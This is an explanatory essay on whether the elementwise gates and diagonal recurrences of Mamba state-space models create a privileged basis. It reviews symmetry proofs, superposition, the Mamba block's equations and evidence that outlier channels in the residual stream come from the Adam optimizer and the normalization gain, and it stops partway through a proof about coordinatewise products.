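# Do elementwise gates and diagonal recurrences give state-space models a privileged basis?

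## What a privileged basis is and how a Mamba block works

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A basis is a choice of axes for the space a vector lives in, and a coordinate is the vector's value along one axis. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, would like to find meaning in single coordinates. For example, one coordinate might rise when the text is in French, and another when a quotation is still open. Whether this can work depends partly on the architecture. A layer has a privileged basis when its coordinate axes differ in kind from all other directions in the space. Without a privileged basis, the choice of axes is arbitrary.

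Most work on this question concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer uses all earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), while a state-space model has a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token. Mamba is the best-known state-space model, and RWKV is a similar family of recurrent language models. Both multiply vectors together coordinate by coordinate, and in both, the contents of memory fade at rates that can differ between coordinates. These operations are a reason to suspect privileged bases in places where a transformer has none.

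### Changes of basis that leave the network's function intact

Take two consecutive linear maps, with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and any invertible matrix $M$. Then

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1)\,x .$$

Replacing the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $M W_1$ and $W_2 M^{-1}$ changes the coordinates of the vector between the two maps but leaves the network's output the same on every input. Such a transformation of the activations, compensated in the weights, is called a function-preserving change of basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses word embeddings as its example. If $M$ is a rotation, the old coordinate 7 of the embedding becomes a blend of many coordinates. Any finding about coordinate 7 in the original network then fails in the new one, although both compute the same function, so there is no reason to study coordinate 7 rather than some other direction.

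An elementwise function between the two maps changes this. ReLU, for example, replaces negative coordinates with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It maps $(0,-1)$ to $(0,0)$, which every later matrix maps to zero. Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees first gives roughly $(0.71,-0.71)$, which ReLU maps to $(0.71,0)$. The rotated network keeps information that the original loses, so changing the next weight matrix cannot make the two agree on all inputs.

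How much freedom is left? Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, settled this for elementwise functions in general. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a partner $B$ with $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, because the next weight matrix can then undo $B$. If $\sigma$ is neither constant nor linear, and is differentiable except at finitely many points, the only candidates are permutations combined with a separate scaling of each coordinate. The proof is short. Differentiating both sides with respect to $z_j$ gives

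$$\sigma'\big((Az)_i\big)\,A_{ij} = B_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

The right side depends only on $z_j$, while the left side depends on every $z_k$ for which $A_{ik}$ is not zero. If row $i$ of $A$ had two non-zero entries, varying a coordinate other than $z_j$ could change the left side but not the right. Each row therefore has exactly one non-zero entry, which means that $A$ cannot mix coordinates.

The allowed scalings depend on the function. ReLU allows any positive factor, since doubling the input doubles the output. The sigmoid and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, allow only permutations. The identity function leaves just two linear maps, so every invertible matrix is allowed again.

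Godfrey and colleagues also checked the result on a small image classifier. They transformed the input to one activation layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random permutation with positive scalings than after a random rotation.

Permutations only relabel the coordinates, and scalings only stretch them, so a feature that sits on a single coordinate still does after either. Scaling does change how large a coordinate is, which matters later, when the evidence consists of measurements of size.

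### Privilege in the architecture and alignment in the trained model

In the architectural sense, a privileged basis is one in which an operation acts coordinate by coordinate, so the weights cannot absorb a general rotation. We can establish this from the model's equations without training the model. Observed alignment, by contrast, is measured in a trained model, and means that the model's activations or features line up with its coordinates more than with random directions.

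The literature does not always separate the two. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the coordinates, so the definition includes the expected effect. By this account, the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis are the tokens, the attention patterns and the activations of the feed-forward (MLP) blocks. This literature calls each coordinate of an MLP block's hidden layer a neuron. The queries, keys and values inside attention have no privileged basis. Neither does the residual stream, the vector that runs through all layers and that each block reads from and adds to, because one can rotate it and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behavior.

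The clearest evidence on whether architectural privilege causes activations to align with the privileged directions comes from very small networks. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it) on small images, using activation functions that act along axes other than the standard ones. In the main example, the compressed layer had 24 neurons and the function acted along 48 directions. Bird swept a cone through the planes that these directions span and measured the share of activation vectors inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the 48 directions or their opposites, with no tendency towards the standard axes. This pattern was absent before training.

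The experiment had no activation function before the compressed layer, so the clustering had to come from what the encoder's weights had learned. Bird also left out normalization and regularization and used plain gradient descent with momentum, because the alternatives could favour a basis of their own. A later paper, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), notes that the experiment had no comparison with functions that treat all directions alike, so it could not show whether the tight clustering depends on the function's form.

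Clustering around an axis does not show that the axis has a meaning. Godfrey and colleagues tested for meaning more directly by counting the units in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, whose activity matched one of a list of predefined visual concepts. The count fell as they rotated the coordinates further from the original axes. In a version of the network without the ReLU at that point, rotation made no difference to the count, and in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a ReLU there, the count rose. Both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ResNet-50 before any rotation. In these image models, at least, the original coordinates were more interpretable than random directions only where an activation function acted on them.

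Activations can also align with the coordinate axes when the architecture gives them no reason to. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) discusses single coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other in the residual stream, even though the model's equations allow that vector to be rotated freely. Evidence that an architecture privileges a basis therefore doesn't establish that activations align with it, or the reverse, and any claim about Mamba has to be specific about which property it concerns.

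Much of the evidence on how trained Mamba models use their coordinates comes from work on quantization, which stores weights or activations in few bits by rounding them to a small set of levels. When one coordinate is far larger than the others, the levels have to cover a wider range, so the other coordinates are rounded more coarsely. Engineers who compress models therefore measure the size of every channel.

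### Superposition, and why a privileged basis is not enough

Even in a privileged basis, a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. Such a coordinate is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has coordinates by giving the features overlapping directions.

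Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a model small enough to inspect completely. It compresses a vector $x$ of synthetic features into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights errors on each feature by that feature's importance. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a linear version keeps only the five most important features. The ReLU version does the same when the features are usually nonzero. As the features become sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, it starts to store more than five, along directions that are not all at right angles.

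The simplest such arrangement puts two features on one axis with opposite signs. The stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the model recovers the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both recovered values are exact unless both features are active at once. If each is active independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand, so the model can store an extra feature with only rare errors.

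Superposition does not need a privileged basis, so it can occur in a word embedding as well as in a layer of neurons. Where there is a privileged basis, superposition guarantees polysemantic units, because there are more features than coordinates to hold them. But polysemantic units do not imply superposition, a point that the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses with a quotation from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's glossary. A layer might hold no more features than it has coordinates, with each feature on its own axis but those axes rotated away from the standard ones. Every coordinate would then mix several features, and a suitable rotation would separate them.

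This is why Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but no guarantee that it will be. In their experience, cleanly interpretable neurons were rare in language models. Something has to single out the axes before individual coordinates are worth examining, but the large coordinates in the transformer's residual stream suggest that the training procedure could do this instead of the architecture.

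### One Mamba block, step by step

State-space models take their form from control theory. A hidden state $h$ changes over time according to $h'(t) = Ah(t) + Bx(t)$, where $x$ is the input, and the output is $y(t) = Ch(t)$. For a sequence of tokens, a step size $\Delta$ is used to convert the continuous equation into an update from one token to the next. Earlier state-space language models used the same $A$, $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ at every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the current input, so that the model can store one token and ignore another.

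The equations below describe Mamba-1, the first version. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), Mamba-2 weights the previous state by a single input-dependent decay factor between 0 and 1. The software package *mamba-ssm 2.3.2.post1* also supports Mamba-3.

The code walk-through *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference* prints the layers of a small model with 24 blocks and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. Each block does the following to the residual vector $r$ of the current token.

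Normalization comes first. The block divides $r$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $g_i$:

$$u_i = g_i\, \frac{r_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} .$$

(Some accounts, including Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, draw the normalization after the block's output has joined the residual stream.)

The input projection is a matrix of size 3072 × 768. It maps $u$ to 3072 numbers, which the block splits into two vectors of length 1536, so each is twice as wide as the residual stream:

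$$(\tilde{x},\, z) = W_{\text{in}}\, u .$$

The vector $\tilde{x}$ goes on to the memory, while $z$ later acts as a gate, a vector that scales another vector coordinate by coordinate. Each of the 1536 coordinates is an inner channel, indexed by $d$.

Next, a short convolution mixes each inner channel with its own recent past, over a window of four tokens. Channel $d$ has its own four weights and sees no other channel. The SiLU function then acts on every channel separately:

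$$x_{t,d} = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(b_d + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_{d,j}\,\tilde{x}_{t-j,d}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(v) = \frac{v}{1+e^{-v}} .$$

From the resulting vector $x$ the block computes the quantities that control the memory at this token:

$$B = W_B x, \qquad C = W_C x, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{softplus}(W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}\, x + \beta),$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(v) = \log(1+e^{v})$ keeps the step sizes positive. $B$ and $C$ have $N = 16$ entries each, and all the inner channels share them. $\Delta$ has 1536 entries, one step size per channel, but the block computes them through a narrow intermediate vector, which restricts how independently they can vary.

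The memory consists of 16 numbers for each inner channel, the state coordinates, with index $n$. That makes 24,576 numbers per block, 32 times the width of the residual stream. The recurrence updates each of them on its own:

$$h_t[d,n] = e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}\, h_{t-1}[d,n] + \Delta_d\, B_n\, x_d .$$

$A$ is a learned table of negative numbers that does not depend on the input. At each step, the stored value is multiplied by the decay $e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}$, which lies between 0 and 1 because the entries of $A$ are negative. In the control equation, each channel has a diagonal matrix $A$, so the channel's 16 state coordinates do not interact during the update, as Ali and colleagues note. Gu and Dao took the diagonal form from earlier models, which had adopted it to reduce computation.

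By default, Gu and Dao start the 16 entries for each channel at $-1, -2, \dots, -16$. With a step size $\Delta_d$ of 0.01, the slowest state coordinate loses half its content in about 69 tokens and the fastest in about 4, so even before training the coordinates retain information for different lengths of time. A large $\Delta_d$ erases the channel's old state and writes the current input strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

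In the second term, $\Delta_d B_n x_d$, the paper's printed formula has $(e^{\Delta_d A[d,n]}-1)/A[d,n]$ in place of $\Delta_d$. The two nearly agree when $\Delta_d A[d,n]$ is small. The documentation page *selective scan* lists the simpler form, $\Delta_d B_n x_d$, as Mamba's default. Both versions treat every state coordinate separately, so the difference doesn't affect the choice of basis.

The longer formula makes the link to older recurrent networks exact. With one state coordinate per channel, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the decay is $e^{-\mathrm{softplus}(v)} = 1/(1+e^{v})$. Gu and Dao write $g$ for one minus the decay and obtain $h_t = (1-g)\,h_{t-1} + g\,x_t$, the classic gated update, in which the single number $g$ sets how much old content is replaced.

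To read the memory out, the block takes a weighted sum over each channel's state coordinates and adds a direct contribution from the input, with a learned weight $s_d$:

$$y_d = \sum_{n=1}^{16} C_n\, h_t[d,n] + s_d\, x_d .$$

The gate follows, and then the output projection, a matrix of size 768 × 1536 whose result the block adds to the residual stream:

$$o_d = y_d \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(z_d), \qquad r \leftarrow r + W_{\text{out}}\, o .$$

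Mamba has no separate MLP block. Gu and Dao merged the MLP's role into the Mamba block, so the block's inner channels are the nearest counterpart to transformer neurons.

Adding state coordinates helped much more when $B$ and $C$, which control what is written to the state and read from it, could vary from token to token. In Gu and Dao's experiments with models of about 350 million parameters, raising $N$ from 1 to 16 then lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 9.73 to 8.71. The same increase lowered it only from 9.88 to 9.81 when $B$ and $C$ were the same at every token.

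The question of a privileged basis has to be answered separately for the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, the 1536 inner channels, and the 16 state coordinates inside each channel. For example, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ can absorb a rotation of the residual stream, leaving every inner channel unchanged. Only normalization, addition and linear maps act on the residual stream, while the convolution, SiLU and the gate act on each inner channel individually. No activation function applies to the state coordinates, which differ from one another in how fast they decay.

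## The residual stream of Mamba and its outlier channels

Mamba's weights can absorb any rotation of the residual stream, so the architecture does not set the stream's coordinates apart from other directions. Yet researchers have measured a few channels with much larger values than the rest in trained Mamba models, apparently in the residual stream. The same thing happens in transformers, and most of the evidence about its cause comes from them.

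### Rotating every matrix that touches the stream

Only one operation on the residual stream treats its coordinates separately: the multiplication by the learned weights $g_i$ in the normalization, known as the gain. The input projection follows immediately, so it can absorb the gain. If $G$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $g_i$, then

$$W_{\text{in}}\,u = (W_{\text{in}}\,G)\,\frac{r}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} .$$

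What remains of the normalization depends only on the length of $r$, which a rotation $R$ leaves alone. Let the stream carry $r' = Rr$ instead of $r$, and replace the input projection with $W_{\text{in}} G R^{\top}$. Then

$$(W_{\text{in}}\,G\,R^{\top})\,\frac{r'}{\mathrm{RMS}(r')} = (W_{\text{in}}\,G)\,\frac{r}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)},$$

and every inner channel, gate and state coordinate in the block has the value it had before. Replacing the output projection with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$ makes the block add a rotated update, and since $Rr + R\,W_{\text{out}}\,o = R(r + W_{\text{out}}\,o)$, the new stream is still a rotated copy of the old one when it reaches the next block. At the two ends of the model, the embedding table has to supply rotated vectors, and the matrix that scores the next token has to absorb the final gain and undo the rotation.

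The gain has to go into the projection before the rotation, because rotating a vector and then scaling its axes gives a different result from scaling first and then rotating. *LightMamba* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Mamba-2 to compress it to four bits. It merges the gain into the input projection, the first rotation into the embedding table, and the last rotation into the output matrix. *ARO* (2026) describes the same symmetry in transformers and notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share a single $R$, since every layer adds to the same vector.

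Some language models use one table $E$ both to embed tokens and to score the next token. After the rotation, embedding requires $E R^{\top}$ and scoring requires $E G_f R^{\top}$, where $G_f$ holds the gain of the final normalization. One table can do both only if all entries of that gain are equal, in which case the common factor can stay in the normalization. Otherwise the rotated model still computes the same function, but it needs two tables, so its embeddings are no longer tied.

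Normalization allows only rotations, reflections and a common rescaling as changes of basis. Stretching a single axis would change $\mathrm{RMS}(r)$ by an amount that depends on the token, and no fixed weight matrix could undo that. An activation function such as ReLU, by contrast, allows stretching axes but not mixing them. One can therefore get rid of an unusually large coordinate in the residual stream by rotating the stream, but not by rescaling that coordinate.

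### Outliers in a transformer's residual stream

If a transformer stores a large feature along a random direction in 1280 dimensions, each coordinate should receive around $1/\sqrt{1280}$ of the feature's magnitude, or about 3%. But Tim Dettmers found that particular coordinates took extreme values in some large transformers. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues asked why these extremes lie along coordinate axes.

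They used a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1280 residual coordinates. They called any value with magnitude above 6 an outlier and ran the model on 128 sequences of 1024 tokens. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers at some point, and later layers had more of these coordinates.

Since the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also wanted a test that needs none, and chose kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. For one token's activations $x_1, \dots, x_d$ with mean $\mu$, it is

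$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2} .$$

A random direction can be generated by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then fixing the vector's length, so a feature that points in a random direction contributes roughly Gaussian numbers to the coordinates. Sums of independent Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If the feature directions are unrelated to the axes, the average kurtosis over many tokens should therefore be close to 3. Elhage and colleagues measured values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

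A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence that activations line up with the coordinates, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, because features that sit on single coordinates could happen to have Gaussian values. Elhage and colleagues consider this unlikely, since they expect many features to be sparse. Kurtosis also does not measure how many coordinates are involved. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a vector has Gaussian values plus one very large coordinate, its kurtosis grows in proportion to its number of coordinates. In a stream of 1280 coordinates, one very large coordinate could raise the kurtosis into the hundreds even if all the other features pointed in arbitrary directions.

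Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Their model used LayerNorm, which depends slightly on the basis because it subtracts the mean over the coordinates and rescales each coordinate separately. They replaced it with a root-mean-square normalization with a single learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

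Limited numerical precision was another possible cause, but the trained model did not need its original axes. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features on their own coordinates. When the researchers rotated all the model's weights, its test loss of about 3.02 nats rose by much less than it varies between random seeds.

In their last experiment, they trained two models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with the shared rotation, the activations were as heavy-tailed as in the original when measured in the basis in which the layers compute.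 With independent rotations, only small tails remained in that basis, mainly in early layers. The outliers thus come from the computation inside the layers and become large only when the layers all work in the same basis.

Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, after ruling out other explanations. They called this conclusion provisional and did not train a model with a different optimizer.

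### Adam and the normalization gain

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of the gradient and another, $v_i$, of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by an amount proportional to $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$. On the first step, this ratio is the sign of the gradient. Suppose two weights have the gradient $(3, 1)$. Adam moves both by the same amount, in the direction $(1, 1)$. If we describe the same problem in axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(2.83, -1.41)$ and Adam's step is $(1, -1)$, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original axes. Adam now changes only the first weight, although the loss is the same function. Plain gradient descent would have stepped in the direction $(3, 1)$ in both cases.

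*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that permuting coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does. Rotations make no difference to gradient descent, or to Muon and Shampoo, two optimizers that process each weight matrix as a whole. Singh trained copies of a transformer that started out computing the same function but had differently rotated query and key vectors. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products of query and key weights differed by 56%.

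Adam also benefits from the original axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in a randomly rotated parameter space, which slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 16%. They did not look for outliers.

Kaul and colleagues ran the experiment that Elhage and colleagues had left open, training GPT-2 models of about 130 million parameters with several optimizers, including a rotated version of Adam called OrthoAdam. For each group of weights, OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the new basis and rotates the step back. The models in the table below also have a modified attention function that lets a head attend to nothing.

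| Gain in the normalization | Optimizer | Perplexity | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole vector | Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| One for the whole vector | RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| One for the whole vector | SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| One for the whole vector | SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| One for the whole vector | OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| One per coordinate | Adam | 26.6 | 230.4 |
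| One per coordinate | OrthoAdam | 26.7 | 380.9 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needed eight times as many steps as Adam, so the comparison between them is confounded by training length. OrthoAdam trained for as long as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity, but the kurtosis was 3, compared with 140 under Adam. When the normalization had a single gain, the basis in which Adam works determined whether the model had outliers.

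OrthoAdam did not remove the outliers at all when the model had one gain per coordinate, and Mamba has this kind of gain. After training, the next projection can absorb the gain, so it gives the architecture no preferred basis. During training, however, each $g_i$ is tied to one coordinate, whatever basis the optimizer works in. The path of training can therefore depend on the axes even when the set of functions the model can express does not. Kaul and colleagues list no SGD run with a gain per coordinate. Such a run would have shown whether the gain can produce outliers without an Adam-like optimizer.

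The gain is not necessary either. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports results for transformers trained using AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with several kinds of normalization. All of them developed outliers, and a version with no learned gain reached the highest kurtosis. Removing normalization altogether, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers even under AdamW. Together, the two studies suggest that Adam is enough to cause outliers without the gain, as is the gain when Adam does not work in the original basis. Adam's dependence on the basis is therefore an important cause of outliers in transformers, but other design choices determine how large the effect becomes.

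OrthoAdam also failed to remove the outliers when Kaul and colleagues returned to the ordinary attention function, even with a single gain. The failure was mostly on the first token. In a longer run of this kind, the kurtosis was 446.4 on that token but averaged 20.2 on the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) treats such extremes as distinct from outlier channels, because they occur at very few tokens, whereas an outlier channel is large at most tokens. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, that study found 10 and 25 outlier channels, none of which contained the massive activations. Mamba has no softmax attention, so this source of outliers should not carry over directly.

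Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier channels are an artifact of the optimizer and represent nothing in the input. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) argues that the related extreme activations at the start token serve a function. In that study, transformers of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the large activation reappeared inside it, again in a fixed dimension. The two views are partly compatible, since a network may need one very large component for some purpose while the optimizer determines whether that component lies along a coordinate axis.

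### Most of the stream does not line up with its coordinates

Outliers involve a small share of the coordinates. If features in the rest of the residual stream also lined up with the coordinate axes, two transformers trained from different random seeds should have similar features on single coordinates, though in a different order. A permutation with some sign flips would then map one model's residual stream to the other's.

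*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small transformer with 512 residual coordinates. For pairs of copies, McCann ran both on the same text and computed the rotation that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's. These rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their eigenvalues were distributed like those of random rotations. The nearest permutation was 29.6 away, where a perfect match would be zero. McCann attributes the small improvement on 32 to picking the best of many permutations.

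To test the rotations, McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, on one copy of Pythia and applied it to another. Without the rotation, it reconstructed the second copy's activations at most layers worse than a constant guess would. After the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of their variance. The two copies seem to share many features but represent them in unrelated directions.

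This result would be hard to explain if most features sat on single coordinates. But it doesn't contradict the outlier studies, because both of McCann's distances depend on the whole matrix. If five of the 512 coordinates matched perfectly between two models, the distance to the nearest permutation would fall only from 29.6 to about 29.45. A transformer's residual stream therefore most likely has a few coordinates with very large values and many features in directions not aligned with the axes. High kurtosis in the residual stream is weak evidence that the other coordinates have individual meanings.

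### Outlier channels in Mamba

In *Mamba-PTQ*, Pierro and Abreu (2024) looked for the same pattern in Mamba. They ran Mamba-130m, which has 24 blocks and 768 residual coordinates, on part of WikiText-2 and recorded each channel's largest absolute value. They counted a channel as an outlier if this maximum was more than six standard deviations from the layer's mean. The input projection, the output projection and the projection that computes $B$, $C$ and the narrow vector used to compute $\Delta$ all had outliers, but in less than 1% of their channels. The projection that expands the narrow vector into step sizes had almost none. Larger Mamba models gave similar results.

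The percentage is low partly because of the definition, since at most one in 36 numbers in any set, or 2.8%, can lie six or more standard deviations from the mean. The existence of any such channels matters more than the percentage, because a random rotation would give the channels similar maxima. A maximum over many tokens also doesn't distinguish a channel that is large throughout from one that is large on a single token.

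Pierro and Abreu tested whether the outlier channels affect the model's performance by setting them to zero and measuring accuracy on six tasks. One of these, LAMBADA, requires predicting the last word of a passage.

| Model | Outliers set to zero | LAMBADA | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | None | 44.25% | 52.64% |
| Mamba-130m | Input projection | 0% | 39.37% |
| Mamba-130m | Projection for $B$, $C$ and the narrow vector | 26.88% | 46.71% |
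| Mamba-130m | Projection for the step sizes | 44.25% | 51.91% |
| Mamba-130m | Output projection | 32.45% | 50.83% |
| Mamba-130m | All of these | 0% | 40.03% |
| Mamba-2.8B | None | 69.24% | 68.46% |
| Mamba-2.8B | All of these | 7.45% | 50.97% |

The averages understate the damage because a model can score well above zero by guessing. The other five tasks are multiple choice, four with two options and one with four, so a model that guesses at random on these and fails LAMBADA completely would average 37.5%. Mamba-130m scored close to that without the outliers at its input projections. Removing all the outliers seems slightly less harmful than removing only those at the input projections because both scores are near chance, where small differences mean little.

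Pierro and Abreu did not report a control in which they set an equal number of randomly chosen channels to zero. The collapse on LAMBADA is so complete that zeroing random channels would probably do less harm, but we can't confirm this without the control. The collapse also doesn't show that the outlier channels carry information about the text. In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) examined some of the largest outlier channels in a transformer and found that their values were shifted away from zero, while an ordinary channel varied around it. If the same holds in Mamba, setting such a channel to zero removes a large constant that the next matrix depends on, much like deleting a bias term, and this alone could make the model fail badly. Replacing the channel with its average value would help show whether the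 harm comes from losing the constant or losing information.

Pierro and Abreu conclude that activation outliers make Mamba hard to quantize. Their method uses one scale for a whole tensor, so at 8 bits a single channel more than 254 times as large as the rest would make the others round to zero. The results for Mamba-1.4b fit this explanation. Quantizing all its weights to 8 bits lowered LAMBADA accuracy only from 64.95% to 63.01%, while quantizing the activations too lowered it to 55.35%. In Mamba-790m, however, quantizing the weights alone reduced accuracy from 61.71% to 1.20%, and in Mamba-130m from 44.25% to 5.53%. Large activations cannot explain those failures, because the activations were still at full precision. The weights may have outliers of their own, since Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their transformers were attached to the outlier channels.

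### Why the optimizer is a likelier cause than the gates

Whether these outliers belong to the residual stream depends on which tensor Pierro and Abreu measured. They call it the "pre-activations" of each linear layer, which could mean the layer's input or its output. At the input projection, the input is the normalized residual vector, which has 768 coordinates, so less than 1% would be at most seven channels. The output has 3072 inner values, which the convolution, SiLU and the gate then act on.

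The pattern across layers suggests that Pierro and Abreu measured the projections' inputs rather than their outputs. They report that outliers at the input projection were mostly consistent from layer to layer, while those at the other two projections followed no regular pattern. All blocks share the coordinates of the residual stream, so an outlier there should appear in the same position in block after block. Inner channels have no such connection, since one can reorder the channels of a single block, along with their weights, without changing the function. The reported pattern fits measurements of inputs, because the input projection reads the residual stream and the other two read inner channels. If Pierro and Abreu had measured outputs, the consistency should have appeared at the output projection instead, since it writes to the residual stream.

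On this reading, the recurring outliers lie in a vector on which no gate or activation function acts. The gated channels affect the residual stream only through $W_{\text{out}}$, which can send each of them in any direction. Nrusimha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer with a billion parameters and in two public models with about 7 billion. Outlier channels were common in the inputs of layers that read the residual stream but largely absent from the hidden layer of the MLP, where an activation function does single out the coordinates. Outliers in these transformers are therefore concentrated where the architecture has no preferred basis, so their presence in Mamba's residual stream is not evidence that its gates align features with coordinates. Outliers at Mamba's output projection could be such evidence, since the gate acts just before it.

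The optimizer, by contrast, acts on every weight that reads or writes the stream. Gu and Dao trained Mamba with AdamW, and all the blocks share a single basis, the condition under which Elhage and colleagues saw large outliers. This makes Adam a more likely cause than the gates. The gain is another candidate. In Kaul and colleagues' transformers, a per-coordinate gain was enough to keep the outliers even with the rotated optimizer, so changing the optimizer alone might not remove Mamba's outliers.

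Nobody appears to have published a Mamba trained with plain SGD or a rotated Adam. *Muon Meets Mamba* (Battalov, Kramin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained Mamba-2 models of 130 million parameters with Muon on the input projections, the output projections or both, and got the best results with Muon on the output projections alone. Muon does not depend on the choice of axes, and the blocks read from and write to the residual stream only through these projections. But AdamW still trained the embeddings, the gains and the output matrix, and the planned measurements covered the loss and the singular values of the weights, not the size of the activations. Measuring the kurtosis of the residual stream in these models would take little compute and would partly test whether Adam causes the outliers in Mamba.

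## Gates and activation functions inside the Mamba block

The inner channels allow fewer changes of basis than the residual stream. Between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, the next full matrix on their path, they pass through the convolution, SiLU, the memory and the gate. Each of these operations handles the channels separately, so a change of basis made at $W_{\text{in}}$ must carry through all of them to $W_{\text{out}}$, and any one of them can rule it out.

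### Multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate

The gate multiplies the memory output $y$ by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$, one coordinate at a time. If $a = b = (1,0)$, their coordinatewise product $a * b$ is $(1,0)$. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns each into $(0.707, 0.707)$. The product of the rotated vectors is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and rotating it back gives $(0.707, 0)$ rather than the original $(1,0)$.

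A later matrix could restore the missing length in this case, but not in every case. If $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$, their elementwise product is zero, but the product of the rotated vectors is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. A matrix that sent this vector to zero would collapse the plane onto a line, so it could not reproduce all the other products.

For the general case, suppose three matrices satisfy

$$M_3\big((M_1 a) * (M_2 b)\big) = a * b \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

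The right side can be any vector, so $M_3$ must be invertible. Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $M_1 e_i$ is column $i$ of $M_1$.

- If $i \neq j$, then $e_i * e_j = 0$. Since $M_3$ is invertible, $(M_1 e_i) * (M_2 e_j) = 0$, so column $i$ of $M_1$ and column $j$ of $M_2$ are never non-zero in the same position.
- If $i = j$, the product is $e_i$, which is not zero. Column $i$ of $M_1$ and column $i$ of $M_2$ therefore share at least one non-zero position. Call it $p(i)$.
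- Two different indices cannot have the same $p$, because column $i$ of $M_1$ and column $j$ of $M_2$ would then overlap. So $p$ is a permutation, and every position belongs to exactly one index.
- If column $i$ of $M_1$ had a second non-zero entry, it would sit at $p(j)$ for some $j \neq i$ and overlap with column $j$ of $M_2$. The same argument works with $M_1$ and $M_2$ exchanged.

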